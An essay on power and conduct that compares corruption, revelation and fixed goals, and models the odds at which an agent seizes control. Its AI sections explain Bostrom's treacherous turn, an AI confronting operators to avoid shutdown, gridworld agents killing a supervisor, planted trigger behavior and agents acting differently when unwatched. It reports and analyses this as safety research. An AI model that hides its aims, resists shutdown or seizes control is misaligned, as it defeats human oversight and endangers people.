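# How an agent with unchanged goals behaves differently as its power grows

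## The question of whether power corrupts or reveals

Some people behave well as subordinates but badly once they are in charge. One common explanation is that power corrupts, making a decent person worse. Another is that power reveals bad character the person had been hiding. A less familiar explanation is that the person's goals stayed the same, but they acted differently because they now had more to gain and less to fear. Much of the recent theory behind this third explanation comes from philosophers who write about artificial agents, but it applies just as well to kings and officials.

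Philip V, who ruled Macedon from 221 to 179 BC, is an early example. He came to the throne as a teenager, relied on older advisers and had a good name among the Greeks, but many of them later thought him a tyrant. The biographer Plutarch, writing some three centuries afterwards, thought power had revealed Philip's character rather than corrupted it. He granted that Philip seemed to have turned from a mild king into a vicious one, but insisted, in a passage quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Climb to Power Conceals* (2025), that there was "no change of character". In Plutarch's view, Philip had become secure enough to show vices that fear had made him hide.

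The historian Polybius, who was born during the reign of Philip V of Macedon, called the saying that office brings out a man's nature unsound. In *The Histories*, he noted that Philip behaved impiously when Taurion and Demetrius were at his side and humanely when Aratus or Chrysogonus was. He also cited Agathocles, a tyrant of Sicily who was notoriously cruel while establishing his rule but mild once he felt safe, which counts against the view that secure power makes people worse. Polybius concluded that advisers and the complexity of affairs push rulers to act against their real principles, so their conduct in office tends to obscure their character.

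He may have conceded too much there. Perhaps the rulers kept to the same aims throughout, and what changed was which acts would serve those aims. Polybius's account of Hannibal, the Carthaginian general, reads quite naturally that way. After Rome took Capua, Hannibal could neither keep watch on all his Italian cities nor split his army to hold them. He abandoned some, moved the people of others out and let their property go to plunder, and many accused him of cruelty. Nothing in the story requires that he had stopped wanting to beat Rome or had started to want suffering. (Hannibal was losing power at the time, which is a reminder that conduct can also get harsher on the way down.)

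### Acton's dictum and Caro's reply

The most famous statement of the corruption view is Lord Acton's "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote it on 5 April 1887 in a letter to Mandell Creighton, which survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, had published a history of the papacy, and the letter defended a critical review of it that Acton had written for a journal Creighton edited. Acton thought Creighton was far too gentle with the medieval popes who built the Inquisition. He objected even more to what he saw as Creighton's underlying principle, that historians should presume popes and kings did no wrong. The famous line follows Acton's reply that any presumption should be against holders of power, and should grow with their power.

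In context, Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is advice about how to judge rulers. He didn't explain how power changes them psychologically. His next sentence complicates the popular reading: great men are "almost always bad men" even when they have only influence, and more so when authority corrupts them. He seems to have believed both that eminent people are mostly bad to begin with and that office makes them worse.

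Psychologists later tried to explain how power might corrupt. *Does Power Corrupt or Does It Facilitate Goal Attainment?* (Ziemiański, 2017) describes a model that David Kipnis developed in the 1970s. In this model, a person who gives orders and sees them carried out starts to regard herself as the cause of whatever her subordinates do. She then rates their work lower, sees them as people who act only under outside pressure, and keeps more distance from them, which makes harsh instructions easier to give. Kipnis's evidence was mostly correlational, so it can't establish that holding power produced these attitudes. The model also mainly concerns what powerful people believe about others, and a boss who thinks less of her staff may still have the same goals as before.

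Robert Caro, who has spent decades on a biography of the American president Lyndon Johnson, gave the best-known reply to Acton. In a passage from *Master of the Senate* (2002), reprinted in Nieman Reports' *The Pulitzer Centennial* (2016), Caro allows that power corrupts but says it is just as true that "power reveals". He reasons that a man on the way up has to persuade others to give him power, so he must conceal the traits that would put them off. Once he has the power, he can stop concealing them.

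Johnson's career suits the argument well. In Diane Coutu's interview *Robert Caro*, Caro describes how the young Johnson made himself what his friends called a "professional son" to older, lonely, powerful men. In college he would sit on the ground and gaze up at a professor on a bench. Later he had Richard Russell, who led the Southern bloc in the Senate, to brunch on Sundays, and Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, to dinner. He kept the two apart so that neither would see him perform for the other. When he later ran the Senate, Johnson used his powers, Caro writes, with "a raw, elemental brutality".

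Over the years Caro put the point more strongly. He told Coutu that power always reveals, and that he had grown less sure it always corrupts. In 2012 he added, in remarks to the *Guardian*, that "Power can cleanse." Kelly quotes this in *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* and connects it with Johnson's push for the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The claim that power always reveals what a leader wanted all along is a strong one. If anything he does in office counts as what he wanted, then no conduct in office could count against the claim. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, ideally from the years before he had power. Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist, looks for evidence from those years in *Power doesn't corrupt. It exposes leaders as they really are* (2019). He recalls that the judge in Richard Nixon's first trial came to doubt the young Nixon's ethics and threatened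 to disbar him. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weak because it is a single episode chosen after everyone knew how Nixon's presidency ended.

### What conduct depends on

Power here means an agent's ability to bring about outcomes it wants, including when others resist. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Money, for example, is an instrumental goal for most people, though a miser may want it for its own sake.

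In this section, corruption means a change in an agent's final goals caused by holding power. A minister who starts taking bribes because he is no longer audited is corrupt in the everyday sense but not necessarily in this one, since he may have wanted money just as much before. Revelation means that power exposes a harmful aim that the agent already had but hid or held back.

New instrumental goals are not a sign of corruption. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on how advanced artificial agents would reason, Bostrom (2012) observes that an intelligent agent has reason to protect its final goals but will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. A senator who never cared about the rules committee and suddenly wants to chair it has probably just learned what the committee controls. Bostrom also notes that people often seem content to let their final values drift, so a theory of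 human rulers can't assume that corruption never happens.

What an agent does depends on its goals, on its beliefs about the world, on the options open to it, and on how it expects others to respond. (Expectations about others are beliefs too, strictly speaking. They deserve separate mention because power alters them so directly.) Decision theory has a compact way of putting this. For each available action *a*, the agent considers the possible outcomes *o* and computes

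EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

where *u*(*o*) is how much the agent values an outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is how likely it thinks that outcome is if it takes the action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total. The goals are in *u*. Beliefs, including beliefs about how people will react, are in P. The options are the list of actions the agent gets to compare.

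Tarsney (2025) uses a model of this kind in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent has the same values in every possible decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events ahead of it, but behaves differently in different trees. He grants that treating an agent as maximizing expected value is a substantive assumption. Real people fit it only roughly. But even someone who never calculates expected value can keep the same values and act very differently when they have more options or the probabilities change.

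Power, in the form of soldiers, money or legal authority, gives an agent more actions to choose from. It also changes how other people are likely to respond: colleagues stop objecting, victims stop complaining, and an employer who could once have fired the agent no longer can. An agent strong enough to consider seizing control altogether will have a takeover threshold, the chance of success above which seizing control is worth more to it than continued cooperation.

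Power can also change an agent's beliefs. In Golosinski's interview *What was Blagojevich thinking?*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky argues that power reveals who people are because it frees them from constraint, but also that it makes them more optimistic and less alert to danger. An official who takes a reckless risk because she now overrates her chances has changed her estimate of P, but her *u* could be unchanged.

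To say that power corrupts is to say that a person's goals got worse, and to say that it reveals is to say that they were bad already. Caro mentions other people's responses only to explain why the climber hides what he wants, and his verdict is about what the man wanted all along. Neither claim covers a person whose final goals contained nothing shameful and stayed the same while her beliefs, her options or the responses she expected changed. In the fixed-goal explanation, which is meant for this case, her conduct changes because her options and risks have changed.

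The fixed-goal explanation and the revelation explanation are easy to confuse because the goals stay the same in both. Johnson's case shows the difference. If he had always enjoyed humiliating people and had suppressed the habit while Russell and Rayburn could still block his way, then the revelation explanation is correct. But he may instead have wanted to run things and get bills passed. In that case, flattery was his best tool when older men controlled his prospects, and bullying became a better one when he controlled theirs. The brutal Johnson would then be no more real than the Johnson sitting on the grass, because he was using what worked both times. Caro's description of the behavior fits either explanation.

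### An official who wants to vaccinate a town

The logic is easier to see with a harmless goal, such as that of a public health official who wants as many people in her town as possible vaccinated against measles and, for simplicity, cares about nothing else. At first she has no authority over anyone. She can hold evening clinics, talk to worried parents and ask local doctors for help. She could also announce that vaccination is compulsory, but people would soon learn that she can't enforce it, and some who might have come willingly would stay away out of irritation. If persuasion would get 70% of residents vaccinated and a bluff would get 50%, she will choose persuasion.

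Then the town council gives her the power to fine people who refuse. Most residents will now obey an order rather than be fined, and she expects 90 in every 100 to be vaccinated, so she issues the order.

Her unchanged goals are enough to explain why she used to be patient and respectful and now threatens people with fines. She values vaccinated residents at the same rate as before, and she chose the order because 90 is more than 70. Someone who watched only her behavior might think that power had corrupted her, so that she now enjoys obedience for its own sake, or that it had revealed she always liked ordering people about and the clinics were a front. Either could be true of a real official, but finding out would take evidence beyond the order itself.

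She may use her authority to compel people, but she won't necessarily do so. If she also cares about people's freedom to refuse, she might decide that the extra 20 vaccinations aren't worth overriding it, and keep running clinics. How more power changes an agent's conduct depends on everything the agent values, including anything that compulsion would damage.

Explaining why she issued the order doesn't excuse her or make the order right. A resident who thinks the fine unjust can accept the whole explanation and still object. This debate has mixed questions of cause with questions of blame from the start. Grant complains that "power corrupts" excuses powerful people. Herbert Butterfield, in a book on historical method reproduced by Eliohs, an online library of historiography, noticed that Acton's thesis could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn him. Acton himself used it to argue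 that rulers deserve harsher judgment than other people. Since the same causal claim can support either leniency or severity, the moral conclusion must depend on some further premise. If anything, a person who kept the same goals and sound judgment as she gained power has less of an excuse than someone whom power really did change.

The fixed-goal explanation also works when the goal is good. An agent with a good goal may act harshly once it gains the power to do so, if harsh means serve that goal. Acton recognized this. In the maxims for historians that he drew up for Creighton, he ranked killing from religious motives as morally the worst kind, and he traced crime to *pars melior nostri*, the better part of us. The test case in his letter was Charles Borromeo, a papal minister who later became a saint. An Italian government had put a price on the heads of some fugitive subjects, presumably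 Protestants, and Borromeo wrote to it that the pope was growing impatient because nobody had yet killed them and claimed the reward. Acton's account does not require that Borromeo's piety was false or that office had changed it.

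## How growing power changes the best action for a fixed goal

The health official took no risk when she switched from clinics to fines. But someone who tries to seize control of a country or a company can fail, and those who fail usually end up worse off than if they had never tried. In such cases, the best action depends on the agent's chance of success as well as on its goal.

Let *C* be the value an agent places on continued cooperation, *T* the value of a successful seizure of control, *F* the value of a failed one, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and fails with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. The agent does better by trying when

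*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*

and, provided success is worth more than failure, this is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

The fraction on the right is the takeover threshold. If *C* = 5, *T* = 12 and *F* = −10, the threshold is 15/22, or about 0.68. When *p* is 0.5, an attempt is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the agent cooperates and gets 5. When *p* is 1, an attempt is worth 12, so the agent seizes control, even though it values each outcome the same as before.

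Doubling all three values, or adding 100 to each, leaves the threshold the same, because it depends only on how far cooperation lies along the range from failure to success, which here is 15/22 of the way. An agent that values cooperating almost as much as ruling will risk failure only if it is very likely to succeed. If it would rather cooperate than rule, the threshold is above 1, so no probability of success is high enough for it to take the risk.

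In this model, the agent's behavior can change suddenly. It keeps cooperating as its chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.6, then stops somewhere between 0.65 and 0.7. Anyone who had watched it grow stronger for years before then would have seen only good behavior.

### What different kinds of power do

Each row below changes one number in the worked example and keeps the others as they were, starting from *p* = 0.5.

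| Change | Value of an attempt | Value of cooperating | Threshold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0.68 | Cooperate |
| Better odds (*p* rises to 0.7) | 5.4 | 5 | 0.68 | Seize control |
| Weaker punishment (*F* rises to −1) | 5.5 | 5 | 0.46 | Seize control |
| Less need for others' help (*T* rises to 24) | 7 | 5 | 0.44 | Seize control |
| Better terms from others (*C* rises to 9) | 1 | 9 | 0.86 | Cooperate |

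Soldiers and money mostly improve the odds. Punishment gets weaker when the agent controls the courts, say, or has a safe place to flee to. The row on others' help is less obvious. A takeover often costs the agent its partners: a king who plunders the merchants can't borrow from them next year. If he then finds a silver mine and no longer needs loans, plunder leaves him better off than it used to. (The last row goes the other way, since people often offer a strong partner a better deal, and power can then make conduct milder.)

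Power can also give an agent new options. Suppose an official who would never risk a coup now appoints the auditors, so he could quietly move some money out of parliament's reach. Success is worth 9 to him, discovery is worth 2, and doing nothing is worth 5. He will move the money if his chance of success is above (5 − 2)/(9 − 2), or about 0.43. He would therefore do it at even odds, although he would still turn down the coup.

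In an early comment on an AI forum, one person argued that cooperation works best only when an agent has no better option, and that exploiting someone easily becomes the better option once the agent has enough power over them. This was a reply to people who hope, based on game theory, that a clever AI will want to cooperate with humans because cooperation works best in the long run. The commenter also predicted that, if the argument is right, evolution should have shaped human brains to exploit others more when they can. That would be a somewhat different mechanism, because the change in behavior would come from evolved instincts rather than the person's own calculation, and the person might simply feel different once in charge.

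Cooperation in repeated games relies on the threat that a cheated partner will retaliate next time. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't deter either of them, because the one who is shot will be dead. The same is true of an agent powerful enough to remove its partners permanently.

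So far *C* has been a number picked for convenience. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives one way to derive it for an AI whose operators may switch it off. The AI earns a reward *r* at every time step, and at each step the operators shut it down permanently with probability *s*. The AI values a reward one step later only γ times as much. The value of cooperating is then *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)). If the AI confronts its operators instead, it takes a one-time loss, misses one step's reward and can no longer be shut down, so confrontation is worth γ*r*/(1 − γ) minus the one-time loss.

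With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 steps' reward, and safety from shutdown after a takeover is worth 99. Confrontation is therefore the better choice unless it loses the AI more than about 49 steps' reward. If the operators would never shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100, so a takeover would leave it slightly worse off even if the confrontation itself lost it nothing. In this model, the AI fights only to avoid shutdown and places no value on control itself.

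These results depend on two assumptions that favor confrontation. A takeover in Saklakov's model can't fail, so *p* is always 1, and the AI that Saklakov calls misaligned puts no negative value on harming or disempowering people. An AI that did mind would count the harm against confrontation, and if it minded enough, it would never confront anyone.

### Waiting to grow stronger

Nothing in Saklakov's model changes over time, so an AI should start a confrontation either immediately or never, depending on whether it would gain from one. Most real agents' prospects rise or fall. An agent that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to wait, even if it would already gain from a confrontation now.

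The threshold formula can account for this through *C*, the value of cooperating, because cooperating today preserves the chance to seize control later. Suppose the agent in the worked example has *p* = 0.7 now and expects *p* = 1 next year. An attempt today is worth 5.4, more than the 5 it would get from cooperating forever. But waiting a year and then seizing control is worth 12, ignoring impatience and whatever the agent earns in the meantime. *C* is therefore 12, which raises the threshold to 1, so the agent waits.

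Waiting is risky too, since somebody might disarm the agent before it acts. If the chance of that is 25% and being disarmed would leave the agent with 0, waiting is worth 9 and the threshold for striking is about 0.86. The agent would still wait at *p* = 0.7 but would strike at *p* = 0.9. An agent whose strength has peaked has a reason to act sooner. If its chance of success is 0.7 now and will be 0.5 from next year on, it should act now or not at all.

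Peaceful behavior is therefore weaker evidence of contentment in an agent whose power is still growing. An agent that still cooperates long after its power leveled off has at least passed up the chance to act at full strength.

### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom calls the AI version of this pattern the treacherous turn: an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future in which self-driving cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a team builds a much more general system and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The system behaves better as it gets smarter, so the team releases it, and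 it then attacks.

In Bostrom's summary, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." Every test in the story took place while *p* was below the threshold. An AI that wished people well and an AI that wished only to get out would both have cooperated, so the researchers couldn't tell from the good results which one they had built.

He warns against reading the idea too narrowly, because an AI might not care about its own survival if it expects the engineers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could even choose to malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers shut it down, believe they have learned an important lesson and trust the next model more. This would improve its successor's chance of taking over, even though its own chance stays near zero throughout.

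In another of his examples, the AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is to be useful, so it answers questions well, behaves charmingly and earns money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal more fully and reliably. Its goal is the same, but it now has more options. It had no worse intention to hide while it was being charming, although it might have to hide the electrode plan for a while if the sponsor could still stop it.

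LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Treacherous Turn* lists two things that an AI gains by passing the threshold. It can take by force what it previously had to trade for. It can also resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals, so it no longer has to look friendly to keep them from trying. The entry also reports a 2016 objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, since lies quickly get complicated. In the rival scenario, the "sordid stumble", an AI with bad values reveals them early enough for people to respond.

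Goertzel doubts that a weak agent with bad values could carry out the cooperative option convincingly, though he does not dispute the arithmetic. His doubt is reasonable for an agent that would have to lie for years. A counterargument on LessWrong is that many tasks reward general capability while few reward having exactly a human's goals, so an agent could become skilled at deception before it acquires good values. Goertzel's objection is also weaker against the sponsor example, where the AI's early good behavior required no lies.

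### The agent and the shopkeeper

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, proposed a toy version of the treacherous turn in 2016, with characters borrowed from a *Legend of Zelda* video game. An agent wants hearts, and a shopkeeper who wants crystals has a machine that makes hearts, so he can give the agent a heart whenever it drops a crystal into his pot. The agent would get more hearts by running the machine itself. To prevent that, the shopkeeper surrounds himself and the machine with ice, and he keeps a button that kills the agent and makes it lose many hearts.

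The map contains a bow whose arrows can break ice and kill the shopkeeper. He would like to forbid the agent to pick it up, but he also wants the crystals that are behind ice. An unarmed agent does best by fetching crystals, but an armed one may do best by breaking through the wall, shooting him and running the machine forever. His precautions make misbehavior harder but also more deadly, because without the wall and the button, the agent could have walked up to the machine and left him unharmed.

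In a world this simple, the supervisor could protect himself with one rule, such as killing any agent that brings the bow within range. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra et al., 2025) points out that a real supervisor may not know whether the agent has the weapon, or may need the agent to work within range.

Michaël Trazzi turned the idea into a working program in 2018. His world is a grid of 6 by 4 squares, and each run lasts 200 steps. The agent starts with a bow, but for the first 100 steps a shot at the shopkeeper kills him only half the time, and the agent loses 10 hearts if it misses. It loses 100 if it touches the heart machine while he is alive. At step 100 the agent gets a bow that never misses, so its weapon's reliability rises from 0.5 to 1, as *p* did in the worked example. The coming upgrade gives the agent a further reason to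 wait before shooting.

Trazzi trained his agent with Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for every situation and action and adjusts each entry based on the reward that follows. After about 2,000 runs, the agent had settled into a routine of delivering crystals for the first 100 steps, then killing the shopkeeper and taking over the machine when the better bow arrived.

This shows that the turn can be the best policy in a simple world, and that a simple program can find it. It doesn't show scheming, because the agent had no model of the shopkeeper's mind, concealed nothing, and killed him many times in training before it learned when killing him was beneficial. In Bostrom's story, the AI has to foresee the benefit and get the turn right the first time.

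### When learning misses the best action

Ashcraft and his colleagues wanted to know whether the turn would also appear in deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They found that Trazzi's agent had memorized one exact sequence of moves and failed completely if they changed anything, even its starting square. A network can in principle learn a more general rule, but their networks struggled to find any solution in Trazzi's original grid.

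They suspected several causes. The grid was the same every time, the rewards ranged from tiny to enormous, the events that mattered were rare, and a small penalty at every step may have outweighed the other rewards. So they built a modified version with random starting positions, and changed the rewards so that a fully armed agent would always earn more by killing the shopkeeper than by collecting crystals. They trained agents on it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

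The turn still didn't appear. Once an agent had learned to collect crystals, it stopped exploring, and it kept collecting them after the better bow arrived, even though it could have earned more reward by doing something else.

Ashcraft and colleagues then deliberately trained the agent to behave this way, using techniques that security researchers use to plant hidden triggers in neural networks. Four copies of the world had no bow and rewarded only crystals. Four others gave the agent the perfect bow from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and taking his hearts. They tested the agent in a world where the bow appeared partway through, and counted a run as a success if the agent left the shopkeeper alone until it had the bow and then shot him. The agent succeeded in 88% of runs, and another network, trained to imitate a scripted expert, succeeded in 89%.

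The scripted expert averaged about 18 points when it had no bow and could only collect crystals, and about 29 when it got the bow midway and turned on the shopkeeper. Agents trained in the ordinary way never found this gain.

The researchers also tried a simpler world from Google DeepMind called the Absent Supervisor. The agent walks to a goal, and the shortest path crosses a square that earns a punishment if a supervisor is present. When the supervisor was there in a random half of the runs, the agent learned to take the long way under supervision and the short way otherwise, with 100% accuracy. Ashcraft and colleagues class this as implanted behavior too. To my mind the line is blurry here—

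since all the agent needed was plenty of experience both with and without the supervisor. That fits the diagnosis for the shopkeeper's world, where the networks could represent the two-part behavior well enough but rarely came across its reward.

The threshold formula gives the best action for an agent that knows its options and their values. A learning system does whatever its training has reinforced, which may be a different action. A system with an incentive to seize control may therefore not do so, possibly because it never discovered that it could. Similarly, a new minister who doesn't know what the emergency powers act allows will behave as if she didn't have the powers.

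Behavior can also mislead in the other direction. The agents with the planted trigger behaved just as if they had discovered the turn themselves, but they had only learned to shoot when they saw a certain bow. These agents were small networks that learned by trial and error. A system that can plan before acting wouldn't need to stumble on the reward first, so their failure to discover the turn themselves is little reassurance about more capable systems.

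### Why a rising agent's promises are hard to believe

Other people can usually see that an agent is growing stronger, and can work out what it will have reason to do later. The agent may sincerely promise not to use its new strength against them, but they have little reason to rely on that promise if breaking it will later be the agent's best action. They may therefore prefer to act while they still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

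The standard treatment is Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a declining country attacks a rising one. He assumes that both countries understand each other's motives perfectly and that these motives never change. War can still happen, as in this example. Two countries divide something worth 1 a year, and each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today, so the whole stream is worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 2, and the winner keeps everything from then on. The rising country would win with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 in any later year.

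From next year, the rising country can demand 0.9 of the prize every year. The declining country would give in, because the remaining 0.1 a year would be worth 1, the same as it could expect from fighting then (0.3 × 10 − 2). If the declining country keeps the peace now, the most it can get is the entire prize this year and 0.1 a year afterwards, worth 1.9 in all. It attacks now because it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from doing so.

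Both countries would have preferred a deal. A permanent split of 60% to the declining country and 40% to the rising one would be worth 6 and 4, against 5 and 1 from war. The trouble is that next year the rising country could demand 90%, and nobody could hold it to 40%. In general, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising country's chances now and later, δ is the discount factor and *c* is the declining country's cost of war, an early attack pays whenever

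δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

The declining country attacks because it dreads the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy there whatever its wider ambitions, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

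The speed of a shift in power can affect whether the two sides fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and both are very patient, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause a breakdown. When power shifts more slowly, the rising side can make large enough concessions now to keep its rival from attacking. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, so it isn't limited to wars between countries.

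Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, war solves it because the winner keeps everything forever, but after many wars the loser can recover and start rising again. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace so they can go on growing, as the waiting agent did. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. A rising state might strike early if it expects others to stop its growth, but the basic model doesn't include that assumption.

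The same problem can arise with AI. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if an AI would lose nothing by confronting humans and both sides know it. Either the AI attacks, or the humans see the danger and shut it down first. Countries racing to build superhuman AI could also face the problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this race and concludes that there is a significant risk of one state attacking a rival before the rival builds it.

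Early action by others can also make the rising agent more dangerous. In the waiting example, a 25% risk of being disarmed lowered the agent's threshold from 1 to 0.86. A 50% risk would lower it to about 0.73, so an agent that would have waited at *p* = 0.8 now has reason to strike first and to hide how strong it is becoming. If it can't hide its growth, it may do better to give away some of its strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

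## Telling corruption, revelation and unchanged goals apart

People who judge a ruler usually know roughly how he behaved before and after he gained power. If he got worse, that record alone can often fit corruption, revelation or unchanged goals, and historians and voters tend to pick one on instinct. They can do better, but the idea of revelation needs clarifying first, because people often confuse it with a claim about who someone really is.

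### Why conduct under power seems more real

A driver might keep to the limit near speed cameras and go much faster on roads without them, though on both roads she wants to arrive early and avoid fines. Her speed on the open road shows how fast she drives when she risks no fine, and her speed near the cameras shows how much time she will give up to avoid one. How she drives on the open road is therefore no better a guide to what she is really like than how she drives near the cameras.

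People who say that power reveals character treat what someone did with power as the real person and what he did without it as a mask. But if his goals never changed, his earlier conduct came from the same goals, when patience was the way to achieve them. If a man was considerate to colleagues for twenty years because he needed them, a full description of him has to include that he is considerate when he needs people.

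Psychologists have found that people's ideas about who someone really is are not very reliable. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reviews experiments on what people think someone is like "deep down". Participants attributed a character's change to his true self when he became a loving father, but to his surface self when he became a deadbeat father. Their answers also depended on their own values. Liberals counted homosexual urges as part of a man's true self, while conservatives didn't. People will even call someone good deep down when everything they know about him suggests the opposite. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one.

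These experiments didn't study rulers, but if the pattern carries over, most people should see a leader who turns cruel as corrupted and one who turns generous as showing their true character, whatever the actual cause. Plutarch and Caro instead took a ruler's worst conduct as revealing, so this bias doesn't explain their view.

The criticism is also compatible with a more modest version of revelation. If a minister is secretly planning to loot the treasury, power can expose that plan whether or not he has a true self.

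There is still a decent reason to pay special attention to what people do with power. A subordinate may be polite out of kindness or out of fear, and an onlooker often can't tell which. If a boss whom nobody can punish is polite, fear is a much less likely explanation. Galinsky and Magee similarly argue that powerful people respond less to the situation around them, so their own leanings affect their behavior more.

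An experiment by Guinote, Weick and Cai, in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?*, is a clear example of revelation. They used a questionnaire to sort 86 people into cooperative and selfish types. A week later they told some of them that their opinion would carry 60% of the weight in a university decision, and the others that theirs would carry none. Everyone then received five tokens, each worth 10 points if kept and 20 to a partner if given away. Among people without power, the selfish types gave away 2.62 tokens on average and the cooperative types 2.42, so the two types were hard to tell apart by their generosity. Among people with power, the selfish types gave away 1.36 and the cooperative types 3.67.

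Those figures come from participants who had just done a neutral word puzzle. The others had unscrambled sentences about cooperation if they were selfish, or about competition if they were cooperative. After that, people with power acted no more in character than people without it. In another experiment, participants chose charities for a donation. When the screen was blank, "managers" were more likely than "subordinates" to choose charities that had come readily to mind two weeks earlier. When participants saw a list of well-known charities, this difference disappeared. The managers' choices depended heavily on whether they saw the list, while the subordinates' choices hardly changed.

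The charity experiment had only 30 participants, and studies that use word puzzles to influence behavior have often failed to replicate, so its details deserve some caution. But *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes a model with a similar implication, in which powerful people follow whichever response is most salient to them. That response comes from their own disposition only when their surroundings don't strongly suggest another. Philip V of Macedon, whose conduct varied with his advisers, would fit this model quite well.

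Rulers also face much stronger pressures than a word puzzle. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of research on power, lists fear of retaliation for past acts as one reason leaders may cling to office. A president who expects to go to prison if he loses has a reason to rig the election that he didn't have as an obscure deputy. If he rigs it, we learn something about him, but his conduct also reflects the threat of prison. Freedom from constraint is a good reason to give someone's conduct more weight only when that person is actually free.

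### Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed an evolutionary explanation that makes these cases even harder to tell apart. He assumed that in ancestral groups a man who gained power could leave more descendants by abusing it, for example by taking several wives and giving his own children more of the meat. But nobody would help him become chief if he announced this aim. He could lie, but people are imperfect liars, so others might catch him.

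Natural selection could get around this problem by producing a man who doesn't need to lie. He sincerely believes that the current leaders are corrupt and that the tribe will suffer unless someone overthrows them, so his voice doesn't give him away when he says so. Once he wins, he finds that he enjoys power and wants to keep it, perhaps still for the good of the tribe. It starts to seem fair to him that he should have several wives after all his work, and that his children should come first.

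Yudkowsky insisted that this man has no hidden plan, even an unconscious one. He was born with the brain circuits that make power pleasant, but he doesn't know about them and isn't working toward the moment when they switch on. They exist because many earlier men fought for power in good faith, abused it and had a lot of children. In a follow-up, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky describes such people as corrupted "not by any plan in their own minds". In general, he says, people do something for what they believe is a good reason, and then other evolved tendencies lead them to turn the action to their own benefit.

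This revolutionary is hard to classify. Strictly speaking, his is a case of corruption, because his goals change when he comes to enjoy power for its own sake. He had no harmful aim before the revolt for power to reveal. But "corruption" suggests that power damaged him, and in Yudkowsky's story it triggered a tendency he had always had. If he had never gained power, neither he nor anyone else would have learned of that tendency.

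Any change of goals, even one that follows a brain injury, can be described as a fixed goal with a condition attached. For example, one could say that the young revolutionary always had the goal of helping the tribe while weak and enjoying ruling it once strong. Formally, *u*, the value he places on outcomes, would then depend on whether he holds power. But if every change can be described this way, no evidence could ever show that power had changed anyone. It seems more useful to treat a motive that power switches on as a separate case, since even a perfect lie detector would not have revealed it in the young revolutionary.

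One commenter on Yudkowsky's account distinguished power to achieve goals from power over other people. Wanting to dominate others needs a special explanation involving human ancestors, but wanting the power to achieve goals doesn't, because almost any intelligent agent can use it. The commenter added that the first kind alone might produce much of what people call corruption.

The distinction matters for artificial agents. Yudkowsky argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that corruption by power is a specific human adaptation, and that a well-designed AI would not develop it. A critic objected that he had not shown this tendency to be unique to humans, and that competition might produce something similar among AIs. Even if Yudkowsky is right, an AI with no desire to rule could still behave very differently once it became powerful, because power would help it achieve its goals.

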